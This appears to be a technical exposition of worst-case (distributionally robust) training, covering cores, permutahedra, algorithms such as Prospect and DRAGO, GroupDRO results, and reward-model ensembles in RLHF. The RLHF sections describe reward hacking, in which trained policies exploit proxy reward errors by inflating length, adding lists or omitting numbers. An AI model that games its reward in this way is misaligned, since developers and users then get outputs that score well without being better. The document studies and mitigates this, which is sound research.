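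Replacing a known mean with bounds on events can overstate the worst case. Suppose the standard assistant's losses are costs in dollars, and the accounts show an average of exactly 1.10 per request but not which kinds of request caused it. The share of hostile requests could be as high as 1.10/4 = 0.275, and the combined share of difficult and hostile requests could be as high as 1. A core built from these bounds allows both at once and gives a worst case of 1 + 3·0.275 = 1.825. The cautious version, at 1.20, then looks better than the standard assistant, even though the standard assistant's average cost is known to be 1.10. A linear programme can include the constraint on the mean directly, alongside any bounds on events, and gives a worst case of 1.10.

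## Training a model on its worst case over a core

Once a developer has chosen a core, an ordinary gradient method can train a model on its worst case. The only change is that the weights on the training examples depend on the current losses. With n training examples and a convex capacity ν on them, each update works as follows:

1. Compute the loss ℓᵢ(θ) of every example i under the current settings θ.
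2. Sort the examples from the largest loss to the smallest.
3. Give the example in place k the weight ν̄(first k examples) − ν̄(first k − 1 examples).
4. Compute the gradient of each loss and add up the gradients with these weights.
5. Move θ a small step against the weighted gradient and return to step 1.

Step 3 is the greedy construction from the proof of the convexity theorem, applied to losses. The weights it produces are the slopes of the Lovász extension, so step 4 can treat them as constants unless two losses are equal. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) computes the gradient in four lines of PyTorch. If the capacity is not convex, a linear programme has to replace steps 2 and 3.

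### The permutahedron

Most work on this kind of training uses a distortion of the uniform distribution, in which each example has reference probability 1/n. Any k examples then have a combined probability of at most g(k/n), whichever examples they are. The worst-case weights are therefore always the same n numbers σ₁ ≤ σ₂ ≤ … ≤ σₙ, with

σₙ = g(1/n), σₙ₋₁ = g(2/n) − g(1/n), and so on.

The largest loss gets weight σₙ and the smallest gets σ₁. Each ordering of the examples gives a corner of the core, so the corners are the permutations of (σ₁, …, σₙ). The core is their convex hull, called a permutahedron.

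Suppose four examples have losses 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The worst-case expected loss is

0.1·1 + 0.2·2 + 0.3·3 + 0.4·10 = 5.4,

while the mean is 4. The core contains every distribution that gives no example more than 0.4, no two examples more than 0.7 and no three more than 0.9. If training lowers the loss of 10 to 2.5, that example drops to second place and its weight falls to 0.3. The example with a loss of 3 then gets the weight of 0.4.

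### Why minibatches bias the gradient

Each update in this loop needs the loss of every example in the data set. Ordinary training avoids this by using minibatches, small random samples whose gradients average to the full gradient. Minibatches don't work as well for a worst case, because an example's weight depends on its rank among all n examples. In a batch of one, the example has weight 1 whatever σ is, so the updates follow the gradient of the ordinary mean.

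For batches of two from the four examples, the developer can merge the weights into 0.3 for the smaller loss and 0.7 for the larger. There are six possible pairs, and their weighted losses average 4.93. Doing the same for other batch sizes gives:

| Batch size | Average weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 5.40 |

With batches of two, the example with a loss of 10 has an average weight of 0.35 instead of 0.4. In effect, the developer is training on a smaller core, with weights of 0.15, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.35.

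For convex losses, Mehta and colleagues prove that the error from this bias is at most a constant times (n − m)/n, where m is the batch size. With 10,000 examples, a batch of 64 lowers that bound by less than 1 per cent. But the bound is pessimistic for large data sets. *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) describes earlier work on CVaR in which the necessary batch size depends on the required accuracy and the share of cases in the tail, but not on n. If losses are between 0 and 1 and the developer wants the mean of the worst 10 per cent to within 0.05, the necessary batch size is 1/(0.1·0.05²) = 4,000 examples, up to a constant factor. A developer who can use batches of that size may not need a special algorithm.

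### Prospect

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) presents Prospect, an algorithm that removes the bias without large batches. Prospect stores one loss per example in a table. At each step it draws an example i at random, computes that example's loss and gradient, and updates the table. It computes the worst-case weights q from the whole table, so they reflect an example's rank among all n examples, although most of the stored losses are slightly out of date. If the table were exact, n·qᵢ times the gradient of example i would on average equal the full weighted gradient.

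A single example still gives a noisy estimate. Prospect reduces the noise with a control variate, a correction whose average is known. It stores the gradient gᵢ from the last time it drew example i and the weight rᵢ that the example had then, and moves θ against

n·qᵢ·∇ℓᵢ(θ) − n·rᵢ·gᵢ + Σ rⱼ·gⱼ, summed over all examples j.

The last two terms cancel on average, so they add no bias. As θ settles, the first two become nearly equal for every example and the noise disappears. The developer can therefore keep the step size constant.

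Ties between losses cause a separate problem. Suppose θ is a single number, two examples have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², and the larger loss gets weight 0.75. The worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 0, where the two losses are equal. But the gradient is about 1 just above 0 and about −1 just below it. With a fixed step size of 0.1, θ ends up alternating between roughly 0.056 and −0.056 instead of converging to 0.

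Prospect prevents this with a penalty like the one in penalised preferences. It chooses the q in the core that maximises the expected loss minus β·D(q), where D(q) is the divergence of q from equal weights. The developer sets the rate β > 0. For the χ² divergence, D(q) is the average of (n·qᵢ − 1)². With β = 1, the weight on the larger loss in the two-example problem rises gradually from 0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.75 at θ = 0.5. In that range the gradient is 4θ, and the same updates converge to θ = 0.

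Finding the penalised weights is an isotonic regression problem, which means fitting numbers subject to a fixed order. With the χ² penalty, the algorithm starts from σ and pools neighbouring losses whose difference is below a threshold, 2nβ times the difference in their weights. Pooling keeps their total weight and brings their individual weights closer together. For the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10, with starting weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.8β. With β = 1, nothing changes. With β = 2, the threshold is 1.6, so the algorithm pools the three smallest losses and changes their weights to 0.1375, 0.2 and 0.2625. The largest loss keeps its weight. Once the losses are sorted, the algorithm takes time proportional to n.

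The convergence theorem assumes that every loss is convex in θ, has a bounded slope, and has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most L. The objective also includes a term (μ/2)·‖θ‖² that keeps the parameters small. Under these assumptions, Prospect converges geometrically to the minimum of the penalised objective for every β > 0 if the step size is small enough. When β is above a certain threshold, the number of steps needed to bring the expected squared distance below δ is on the order of

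(n + n·σₙ·(1 + L/μ)) · log(1/δ).

The factor n·σₙ is the ratio of the largest weight to an equal share. It is 1.6 in the four-example case and 2 for CVaR on the worst half of the data. For smaller β, the bound on computation listed in *DRAGO* contains terms that grow at least as fast as n³, so the guarantee is of little use for a large data set. The penalised minimum is exactly the worst-case minimum if β is small enough and all the losses differ at that point, but in the two-example problem the losses are equal there. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, which minimax duality also needs. Mehta and colleagues leave the non-convex case to future work.

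### Experiments with Prospect

All the models in the experiments were linear, some on top of fixed features from a neural network. The three sets of weights were those that give CVaR on the worst half of the data, those that give the expected loss on the worse of two random examples, and those that grow exponentially with rank. The experiments compared Prospect with two minibatch methods that used batches of 64, with Saddle-SAGA, which updates both θ and q by gradients, and with LSVRG, the algorithm from the 2022 paper, which recomputes all the losses at intervals.

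On five regression data sets with 244 to 7,654 examples, the minibatch methods failed to reach the minimum at any learning rate. Prospect was at least as fast as the other two, and often much faster. With exponential weights on the smallest data set, Prospect took 40 passes through the data to reach the same precision that Saddle-SAGA reached in 64.

Better optimisation had less effect on the outcomes a developer would care about. In predicting hospital readmission for diabetes patients, the difference between predictions for men and women was 0.82 per cent with Prospect and 1.38 per cent with LSVRG. On an income data set, however, a minibatch method that was still far from the minimum of its objective had a smaller difference between racial groups than Prospect. On 10,000 Amazon reviews, with test reviews from new reviewers, the error rate on the worst star rating was 77.4 per cent for Prospect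 and 77.5 per cent for Saddle-SAGA. Both methods had nearly solved the training problem, but their classifiers were still wrong about most reviews with that rating.

### Later methods

*SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) minimises the worst-case loss over the permutahedron itself. It penalises the change in the weights since the last update, rather than their distance from equal weights. This penalty is zero once the weights stop changing, so it doesn't move the solution. In the two-example problem, SOREL would let the weights settle at 0.5 each. It updates the weights about once per pass through the data. After k weight updates, its error shrinks roughly like 1/k², which is close to the best possible rate for minimising this worst-case loss, but the proof again assumes convex losses.

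DRAGO keeps the penalty and works with any closed convex set of weights on the training examples that contains the equal weights. It therefore covers KL balls and cores that are not permutahedra, if the developer can compute the penalised worst case. It updates its tables in blocks, and its guarantee for small β is much better than Prospect's. On a regression task with 6,553 examples, DRAGO reduced the error to 10⁻⁷ of its starting value within a second, while LSVRG reached only 10⁻² in the same time. On a task of classifying emotions in text, DRAGO came close to 10⁻⁵ within four seconds, and the errors of LSVRG and minibatch training were 100 to 1,000 times larger. These models were linear too, with 270 parameters in the text task.

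Researchers have also used reweighting to train large language models, though with sets that are not cores. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model. The method splits each response into at most eight spans, at words or word fragments that the model gave a low probability, and puts more weight on spans with a high loss. The weights are the worst case over a KL or χ² ball. A developer could use a permutahedron instead by replacing these weights with sorted weights.

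Reweighting raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Results on coding were mixed. The KL version gained 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, no more than plain supervised fine-tuning did, and lost 2.4 points on HumanEval. Reweighting added 16 to 17 per cent to the training time. Jin and colleagues compute the weights within each minibatch, so their method has the bias described above.

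### When robust training ranks classifiers by their error rate

Even a perfect optimiser is no help if the robust objective prefers the same models as the ordinary one. This happens when a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The Choquet integral then has a single step, from 0 to 1, and its weight is the upper bound on the probability of an error. If the capacity is a distortion and the classifier has error rate e under the reference distribution, then

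worst-case error rate = ν̄(error) = g(e).

Since g never falls as the error rate rises, a classifier with a lower error rate never has a higher worst-case error rate. For CVaR on the worst share α of cases, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that a classifier with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of min{1, e/α}. At α = 0.1, error rates of 4 and 6 per cent give worst-case error rates of 40 and 60 per cent. All classifiers with an error rate of α or more have a worst-case error rate of 100 per cent, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

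The same result holds for some sets that are not cores, such as KL balls. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved it for balls built from any f-divergence in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* It holds because all these sets are law-invariant, meaning that any two events with the same reference probability have the same upper bound. A developer who uses the robust error rate to choose settings such as regularisation strength will therefore make the same choice as one who uses ordinary accuracy, unless the worst-case error rate has reached 1. *Obtaining Explainable Classification Models using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives the two-valued loss as a reason not to minimise the robust error rate directly when training rule-based classifiers.

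Most classifiers train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which takes many values, so robust training can change the result, but the change may not be useful. Hu and colleagues show that, for a model with a single numerical output, any point where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle under a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. This is because the worst-case weight is an increasing function of the loss, so multiplying the gradient by it gives the gradient of a steeper loss. The argument also works for a distortion if the losses are all different.

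A capacity avoids the collapse if it has different upper bounds for events with the same reference probability. The simplest way to achieve this is to define the capacity on groups. Suppose 90 per cent of cases come from a majority group and 10 per cent from a minority. One classifier is wrong on 2 per cent of majority cases and 50 per cent of minority cases, and another is wrong on 8 per cent of each. Their overall error rates are 6.8 and 8 per cent, so the first has the lower risk under every strictly increasing distortion. Now treat the two groups as the outcomes, with their error rates as losses, and let the minority share range from 10 to 30 per cent. The worst case is 0.7·0.02 + 0.3·0.5 = 16.4 per cent for the first classifier and 8 per cent for the second. This set is a core on the two groups but not on the individual cases, because the mix of cases within each group stays fixed.

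Hu and colleagues tested this idea with a KL ball around the class shares. On a census data set, ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, which rose to 30.4 under the worst class shares. A KL ball on individual examples gave almost the same rates, 15.4 and 30.4. The ball on class shares raised the ordinary error rate to 18.7 per cent but cut the worst-case rate to 19.1. On satellite images, however, the ball on class shares raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2 to 32.2 per cent and left the worst-case rate at about 39.5.

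Randomising the classifier also avoids the collapse. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of cases, with at most one of them wrong on any case. Picking one of the five at random for each case is also right 90 per cent of the time, but no case has more than a 20 per cent chance of an error. The mean error over the worst tenth of cases is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for any single classifier. They train such collections by boosting, which adds one classifier at a time and gives more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. On four benchmarks, this did better on the worst cases than training a single classifier. Randomising spreads errors more fairly, but it is weak protection against a hostile user who can repeat a request until an error occurs.

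### When the model fits every training example

If every training loss is zero, every weighted average of the losses is also zero, so the worst case equals the mean. Large networks can often fit all their training data, and reweighting the data then doesn't change the average loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this with GroupDRO on three data sets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but the background usually indicates the answer, and only 56 of 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" are misleadingly common in the contradictions. The table gives the percentage accuracy on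 the worst group in the test data.

| Data set | Ordinary, full training | GroupDRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | GroupDRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full training, ordinary training and GroupDRO were both right on at least 99 per cent of the training examples in every group, and GroupDRO had a clear advantage only on Waterbirds. Stopping early left some training loss, which was concentrated in the rare groups under ordinary training but not under GroupDRO. A much stronger penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks but didn't help on MultiNLI. These changes lowered GroupDRO's average accuracy by at most about four points.

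The smallest groups also had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√(group size) to each group's training loss, with the constant C chosen on validation data. Together with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent. Part of the benefit doesn't require training on the worst case. When they tuned every method, sampling all groups equally often reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds, against 91.4 for GroupDRO, and 83.3 on CelebA, against 88.9. The difference between the methods was larger on MultiNLI, where equal sampling reached 64.8 per cent and GroupDRO 77.7.

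*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights can have no effect on the final model. In a linear model with squared loss, each update adds some combination of the n input vectors to the parameters, whatever the weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent and there are more parameters than examples, only one point reachable by such updates fits all n examples. Any reweighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as ordinary training. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and GroupDRO all converged to the same model.

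They extend the result to very wide networks, whose predictions on any test input become the same as after ordinary training. The proof assumes that training continues indefinitely and that each example's weight settles at a positive limit. Weights from a permutahedron may not meet the second condition, because they can keep switching as losses approach a tie, and CVaR gives some examples no weight. Zhai and colleagues also show that a penalty on the parameters changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to raise the training error noticeably. They cite comparisons on realistic data sets in which robust methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

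For classification, the shape of the loss can restore the effect of the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to losses that shrink exponentially. Let m be the margin, which measures how clearly the model favours the correct answer. Cross-entropy is close to e^(−m) for large m, and a weight w changes it to

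w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

The weight has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin, which matters less as margins grow during training. If the loss instead shrinks like 1/m, a weight of w acts like dividing the margin by w, which matters however large the margins become. In experiments with neural networks, the slower-shrinking loss raised test accuracy by up to 9 per cent compared with cross-entropy under reweighting.

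The weights that worked best in their theory were too extreme to be realistic probabilities. If one class has ten times as many training examples as the other and the test data are balanced, the usual correction multiplies the losses of the rare class by 10. Their theorem for the 1/m loss uses a factor between 500 and 2,000. With a factor of 1,000, the rare class has 99 per cent of the total weight but makes up only half of the test data. A developer who trains this way has to treat the weights as settings to tune, because they no longer come from a core that describes plausible conditions.

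These results all concern sets that only reweight the training examples. A contamination core that allows unseen cases, such as the one with a bulk set, still includes losses that training can reduce after the model has fitted its data. More data or better pretraining can also help, since Zhai and colleagues find that the final model depends on the examples and the starting point even when it doesn't depend on the weights. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes, which may leave substantial training losses. They can check this by computing the worst-case weighted loss on the training data. If it is close to zero, further reweighting of the same data is unlikely to change the model much.

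## Using a core when the reward is unreliable

Reweighting the training examples helps only if the loss on each example is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score itself is in doubt. The developer usually fits the reward model r to people's comparisons of two answers with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer y to y′ for prompt x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

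Training against r adjusts the policy π, the probability that the language model gives each answer. It usually also subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between π and the starting policy, so that the model doesn't drift too far from that policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard test for reward over-optimisation. A large "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of people, and a smaller proxy model learns from those labels. As training moves the policy away from its starting point, the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from that starting point, then levels off or falls as the policy over-optimises the proxy.

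More comparisons postpone the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as choosing the best of many random draws on the basis of M comparisons. With a KL budget of K, the true reward can rise by at most about

σ·√(2·min{K, log M}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and the formula leaves out a factor for how many of the compared answers suit a given prompt. They tested this form with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 41 per cent. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, since a larger one mostly gives the policy room to exploit the proxy's errors.

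### What the states are

A core needs states that the developer doesn't control. The kinds of request qualify, but a core over requests varies only how often each kind arrives and still relies on the reward model's score for every answer. The token-level method of Jin and colleagues, which reweights parts of an answer, also relies on these scores. Answers are a poor choice of states because the policy determines how often each one occurs.

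A better option is to train several reward models and let state i mean that model i is right. A distribution in the core then assigns weights q₁, …, qₘ to the m models, and ν(A) is the least total weight that the models in A can have. Because higher scores are better, the cautious score of an answer is the Choquet integral of its m scores with respect to ν. If ν is convex, this equals the lowest weighted average of the scores that the core allows.

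*RIGA* (2023) uses the Choquet integral to combine several criteria and notes two special cases. An additive capacity gives an ordinary weighted sum. A capacity that depends only on a set's size gives an ordered weighted average, with fixed weights on the lowest score, the second lowest and so on. For example, if five reward models give an answer the scores 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the first weight applies to the 1 and the second to the 4.

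| Rule | ν for a set of j models, j < 5 | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | j/5 | 4.0 |
| 80 per cent mean, 20 per cent worst model | 0.8·j/5 | 3.4 |
| Average of the worst two | 0 up to j = 3, then 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Worst model | 0 | 1.0 |

The second rule is ε-contamination. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains on a similar compromise between a nominal reward and the worst case over an uncertainty set, because training on the worst case alone reduces ordinary performance too much.

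A variance penalty generally isn't equivalent to a worst case over a core. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. The variance here is 2.4, so λ = 0.5 gives 2.8, which looks reasonable, but λ = 2 gives −0.8, which is below every model's score. The penalty can also lower an answer's result when one of its scores rises. If two models both give 0 and one score then rises to 10, the result with λ = 0.5 falls from 0 to 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. This can't happen with a worst case over a core, because raising one score never lowers any weighted average.

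Subtracting the standard deviation instead is only partly better. With two models, the mean minus one standard deviation is the lower score, which is a Choquet integral. With five models that score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, it is 2 − 4 = −2, again below every score. For five models, the result is guaranteed not to fall below the lowest score only if the developer subtracts at most half a standard deviation. It is then the worst-case weighted average over a ball of weights, which cannot be a core because its boundary is curved.

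### The KL-robust reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste's rules from one formula. The formula applies penalised preferences to the reward models: the opponent chooses the weights q on the models and pays β times the KL divergence of q from the original weights. With equal original weights, the opponent's best choice makes qₖ proportional to e^(−rₖ/β), and the resulting reward is

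−β · log[ (e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−rₘ/β)) / m ].

When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to move and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to 0, moving is free and the formula gives the worst model. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For the scores 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5:

| β | KL-robust reward | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
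|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | −0.80 |

The variance penalty therefore works as an approximation when β is large. Hahami and colleagues give an example where it fails, in which eight of ten models give a suspect answer a high score and two give it a low one. They still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five models.

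The formula doesn't correspond to a core, except in its two limits, because a core puts a fixed cap on the weights instead of a gradual penalty. With a core, the developer has to defend a statement such as "no single model gets more than half the weight" instead of a value of β. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the coefficient on the policy's own KL penalty, so there is one less setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

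Their paper also contains a derivation with the opposite result. If the developer averages over the uncertain reward in a standard Bayesian model of control, both minus signs in the formula disappear. The five scores then give 4.61 at β = 1, so disagreement raises the reward above the mean. The reason to count doubt against an answer is therefore not mathematical but reward hacking, since training searches for answers that some model overrates. The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

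### One answer or the whole policy

All these rules combine the scores of one answer at a time. A developer can instead average each reward model's scores over all the policy's answers, then take the worst case. Suppose two reward models score three possible answers to a prompt, and the core allows any weighting of the two models.

| Policy | First model | Second model | Worst case answer by answer | Worst case over the policy |
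|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B with equal chances | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Taking the worst case answer by answer selects C. Taking it over the whole policy selects the even mixture, which averages 2 whichever model is right. No policy does better, because the two models' averages never sum to more than 4. In general,

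average over answers of [ min over q of Σ qₖ·rₖ ] ≤ min over q of [ Σ qₖ · (average of rₖ over answers) ],

since the opponent on the left can change the weights after seeing each answer, while the opponent on the right must choose them once. The two sides are equal if the core contains a single distribution. In the example, the answer-by-answer rule stops choosing C once each model has a weight of at least 0.25, because A and B are then worth at least 1 each.

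Researchers who study learning with several objectives disagree about whether to combine the scores of each outcome before averaging over outcomes or after. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) gives the usual names: "expected scalarised returns" for combining first and "scalarised expected returns" for averaging first. Combining first suits a policy that runs once, and averaging first suits one that runs many times. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prefers to combine first, because a policy that gives everything to one of two users, chosen at random, looks fair on average but is unfair every time. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages first, then applies sorted weights, like those of an ordered weighted average, to the expected returns. It argues that combining first can't guarantee fair treatment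 across objectives.

Unlike two users, who both exist, two conflicting reward models can't both be right about what people want. If the first model is right, the mixture earns 4 on half of its answers and 0 on the other half, so a developer who cares about the average gets 2. Averaging first is therefore the natural choice when one unknown reward applies throughout. Working answer by answer makes sense if a single bad answer does serious harm, because half of the mixture's answers are certain to be worth 0.

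The same choice arises across prompts, even for a policy that never randomises. Suppose one prompt allows A or C and another allows B or C. Answering A to the first and B to the second averages 2 under either reward model, but the average falls to 0 if an opponent can pick a different model for each prompt. The developer has to decide whether a reward model that is wrong about coding questions could still be right about medical ones.

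Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) take the worst case over the whole policy in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They keep a single reward model and vary only its last-layer weights, within an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the training comparisons. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. An ellipsoid is not a core, but the comparison between one worst case for the whole policy and a separate worst case for each answer is the same.

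To train this way with a core over models, the developer scores a batch of answers with every model, averages each model's scores over the batch, sorts the averages and assigns each model a weight that applies to every answer in the batch. Small batches bring back some of the pessimism. For the even mixture of A and B, a batch of one gives a worst case of 0, the same as working answer by answer. The average worst case is 1 with batches of two and 1.80 with batches of 64, compared with the true value of 2.

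### Scores need a common zero

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that minimums and medians across models are meaningless if the models have settled on different constants. In the three-answer example, the constant alone decides which answer has the best lowest score:

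| Added to the second model's scores | Lowest score of A | Lowest score of B | Lowest score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | A |
| −10 | −10 | −6 | −9 | B |

After a shift of 10 in either direction, one model always has the lower score, so the other has no influence. Averaging over the policy first doesn't help. With fixed weights, such as those of the mean, the constants add the same amount to every answer's score, so the ranking stays the same. The problem arises whenever the weights depend on the scores, and the purpose of a core with more than one member is to let them do so.

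Putting all models on the same overall scale isn't enough either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that models can still have different offsets on individual prompts, which add to the measured disagreement even when the models rank every answer identically.

There are several repairs. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during reward training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Zhang and colleagues subtract the score of reference answers, such as good human answers or answers from the starting policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method trains several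 versions of the model on separate parts of the data, each with an implicit reward proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become than under the starting model. It subtracts from each reward that version's average over answers to the same prompt in the rest of the data, then takes the lowest result. The method improved on ordinary DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

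The choice of zero still affects the result. If A is the reference answer, the scores become (0, 0) for A, (−4, 4) for B and (−3, 1) for C, so A has the best worst case. The reference answer always looks certain because every model gives it 0. Using it as zero makes sense if it comes from the current system, since the worst case then measures the improvement over what users already have, but is arbitrary if it is an answer that happened to be in the data.

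### Errors that all the models share

The first ensemble results were encouraging. Coste and colleagues used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To imitate disagreement among people, they reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. They tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The worst-model rule and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, even with 12,500 draws, while taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

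Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 90 per cent of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3 per cent with members that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent with a single model. Averaging the members' scores was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them, and taking the minimum was worse.

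But all of the ensembles failed in the same ways as their members. About 8 per cent of the helpful-assistant answers in the human data contained lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured general quality, and left out numbers when it measured factual consistency. Every member rewarded these habits, so the members' scores did not disagree about them.

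A core over the models has the same weakness. Suppose model k's score for an answer is the true reward plus a shared error c plus its own error uₖ. Since the weights sum to 1, every weighted average is

true reward + c + Σ qₖ·uₖ.

The opponent can choose among the models' individual errors but can't remove their shared bias, c. Even the largest possible core, which allows all weights, therefore excludes the true reward unless the individual errors happen to cancel c. Adding more models doesn't help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training on its mean converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

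Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging reward models reduces the overestimate that comes from searching for the highest-scoring answer. If J models have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)·ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are as accurate as 1.67 independent ones, and adding more can never match the accuracy of more than 2. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true reward on average by at most √(2·v·log n), where n is the number of answers searched and v is the variance of the mean's error. With n = 100 and individual errors of variance 1, that bound is 3.03 for one model, 2.35 for the five correlated models and 1.36 for five independent ones.

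They also prove that the scores can't reveal an error shared by all the models. Adding any function of the answer to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no amount of score data can distinguish the two cases. A developer who sets the size of the core by how much the models disagree will therefore choose a small core when the models all make the same mistake.

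Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements of the trained policy's answers or a program that checks whether code runs. One outside judge is not enough to measure the error, because noise in that judge raises or lowers the apparent error of all the models together, which looks exactly like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors avoid this problem, and suggest using judges that work in different ways.

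Adding plain contamination to the core doesn't solve the problem either. If a share ε of the weight can go to any reward function with a minimum of 0, the worst such function gives 0 to every answer, so all cautious scores shrink by the same factor and their ranking doesn't change. The core needs an extra state whose reward differs between answers. Suppose all five models give a list one point more than a plain answer, and the developer adds a sixth scorer that gives it three points less. If the sixth scorer can have a weight of up to 0.3, the list's worst-case advantage is 0.7·1 − 0.3·3 = −0.2, and the plain answer wins. Adding a scorer works only for failures the developer has already thought of.

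### Optimising the worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a single proxy and let the true scores differ from it. Their set is a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions. They prove that only the average reward function matters, so the ball reduces to the condition that, for each prompt, the absolute differences between the true and proxy scores, summed over all possible answers, are at most δ.

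Instead of the lowest reward in this set, they minimise the largest regret, meaning how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward. For a prompt whose answers have proxy scores r̂ᵢ and probabilities πᵢ,

worst-case regret = δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δ·πᵢ) − Σ πⱼ·r̂ⱼ.

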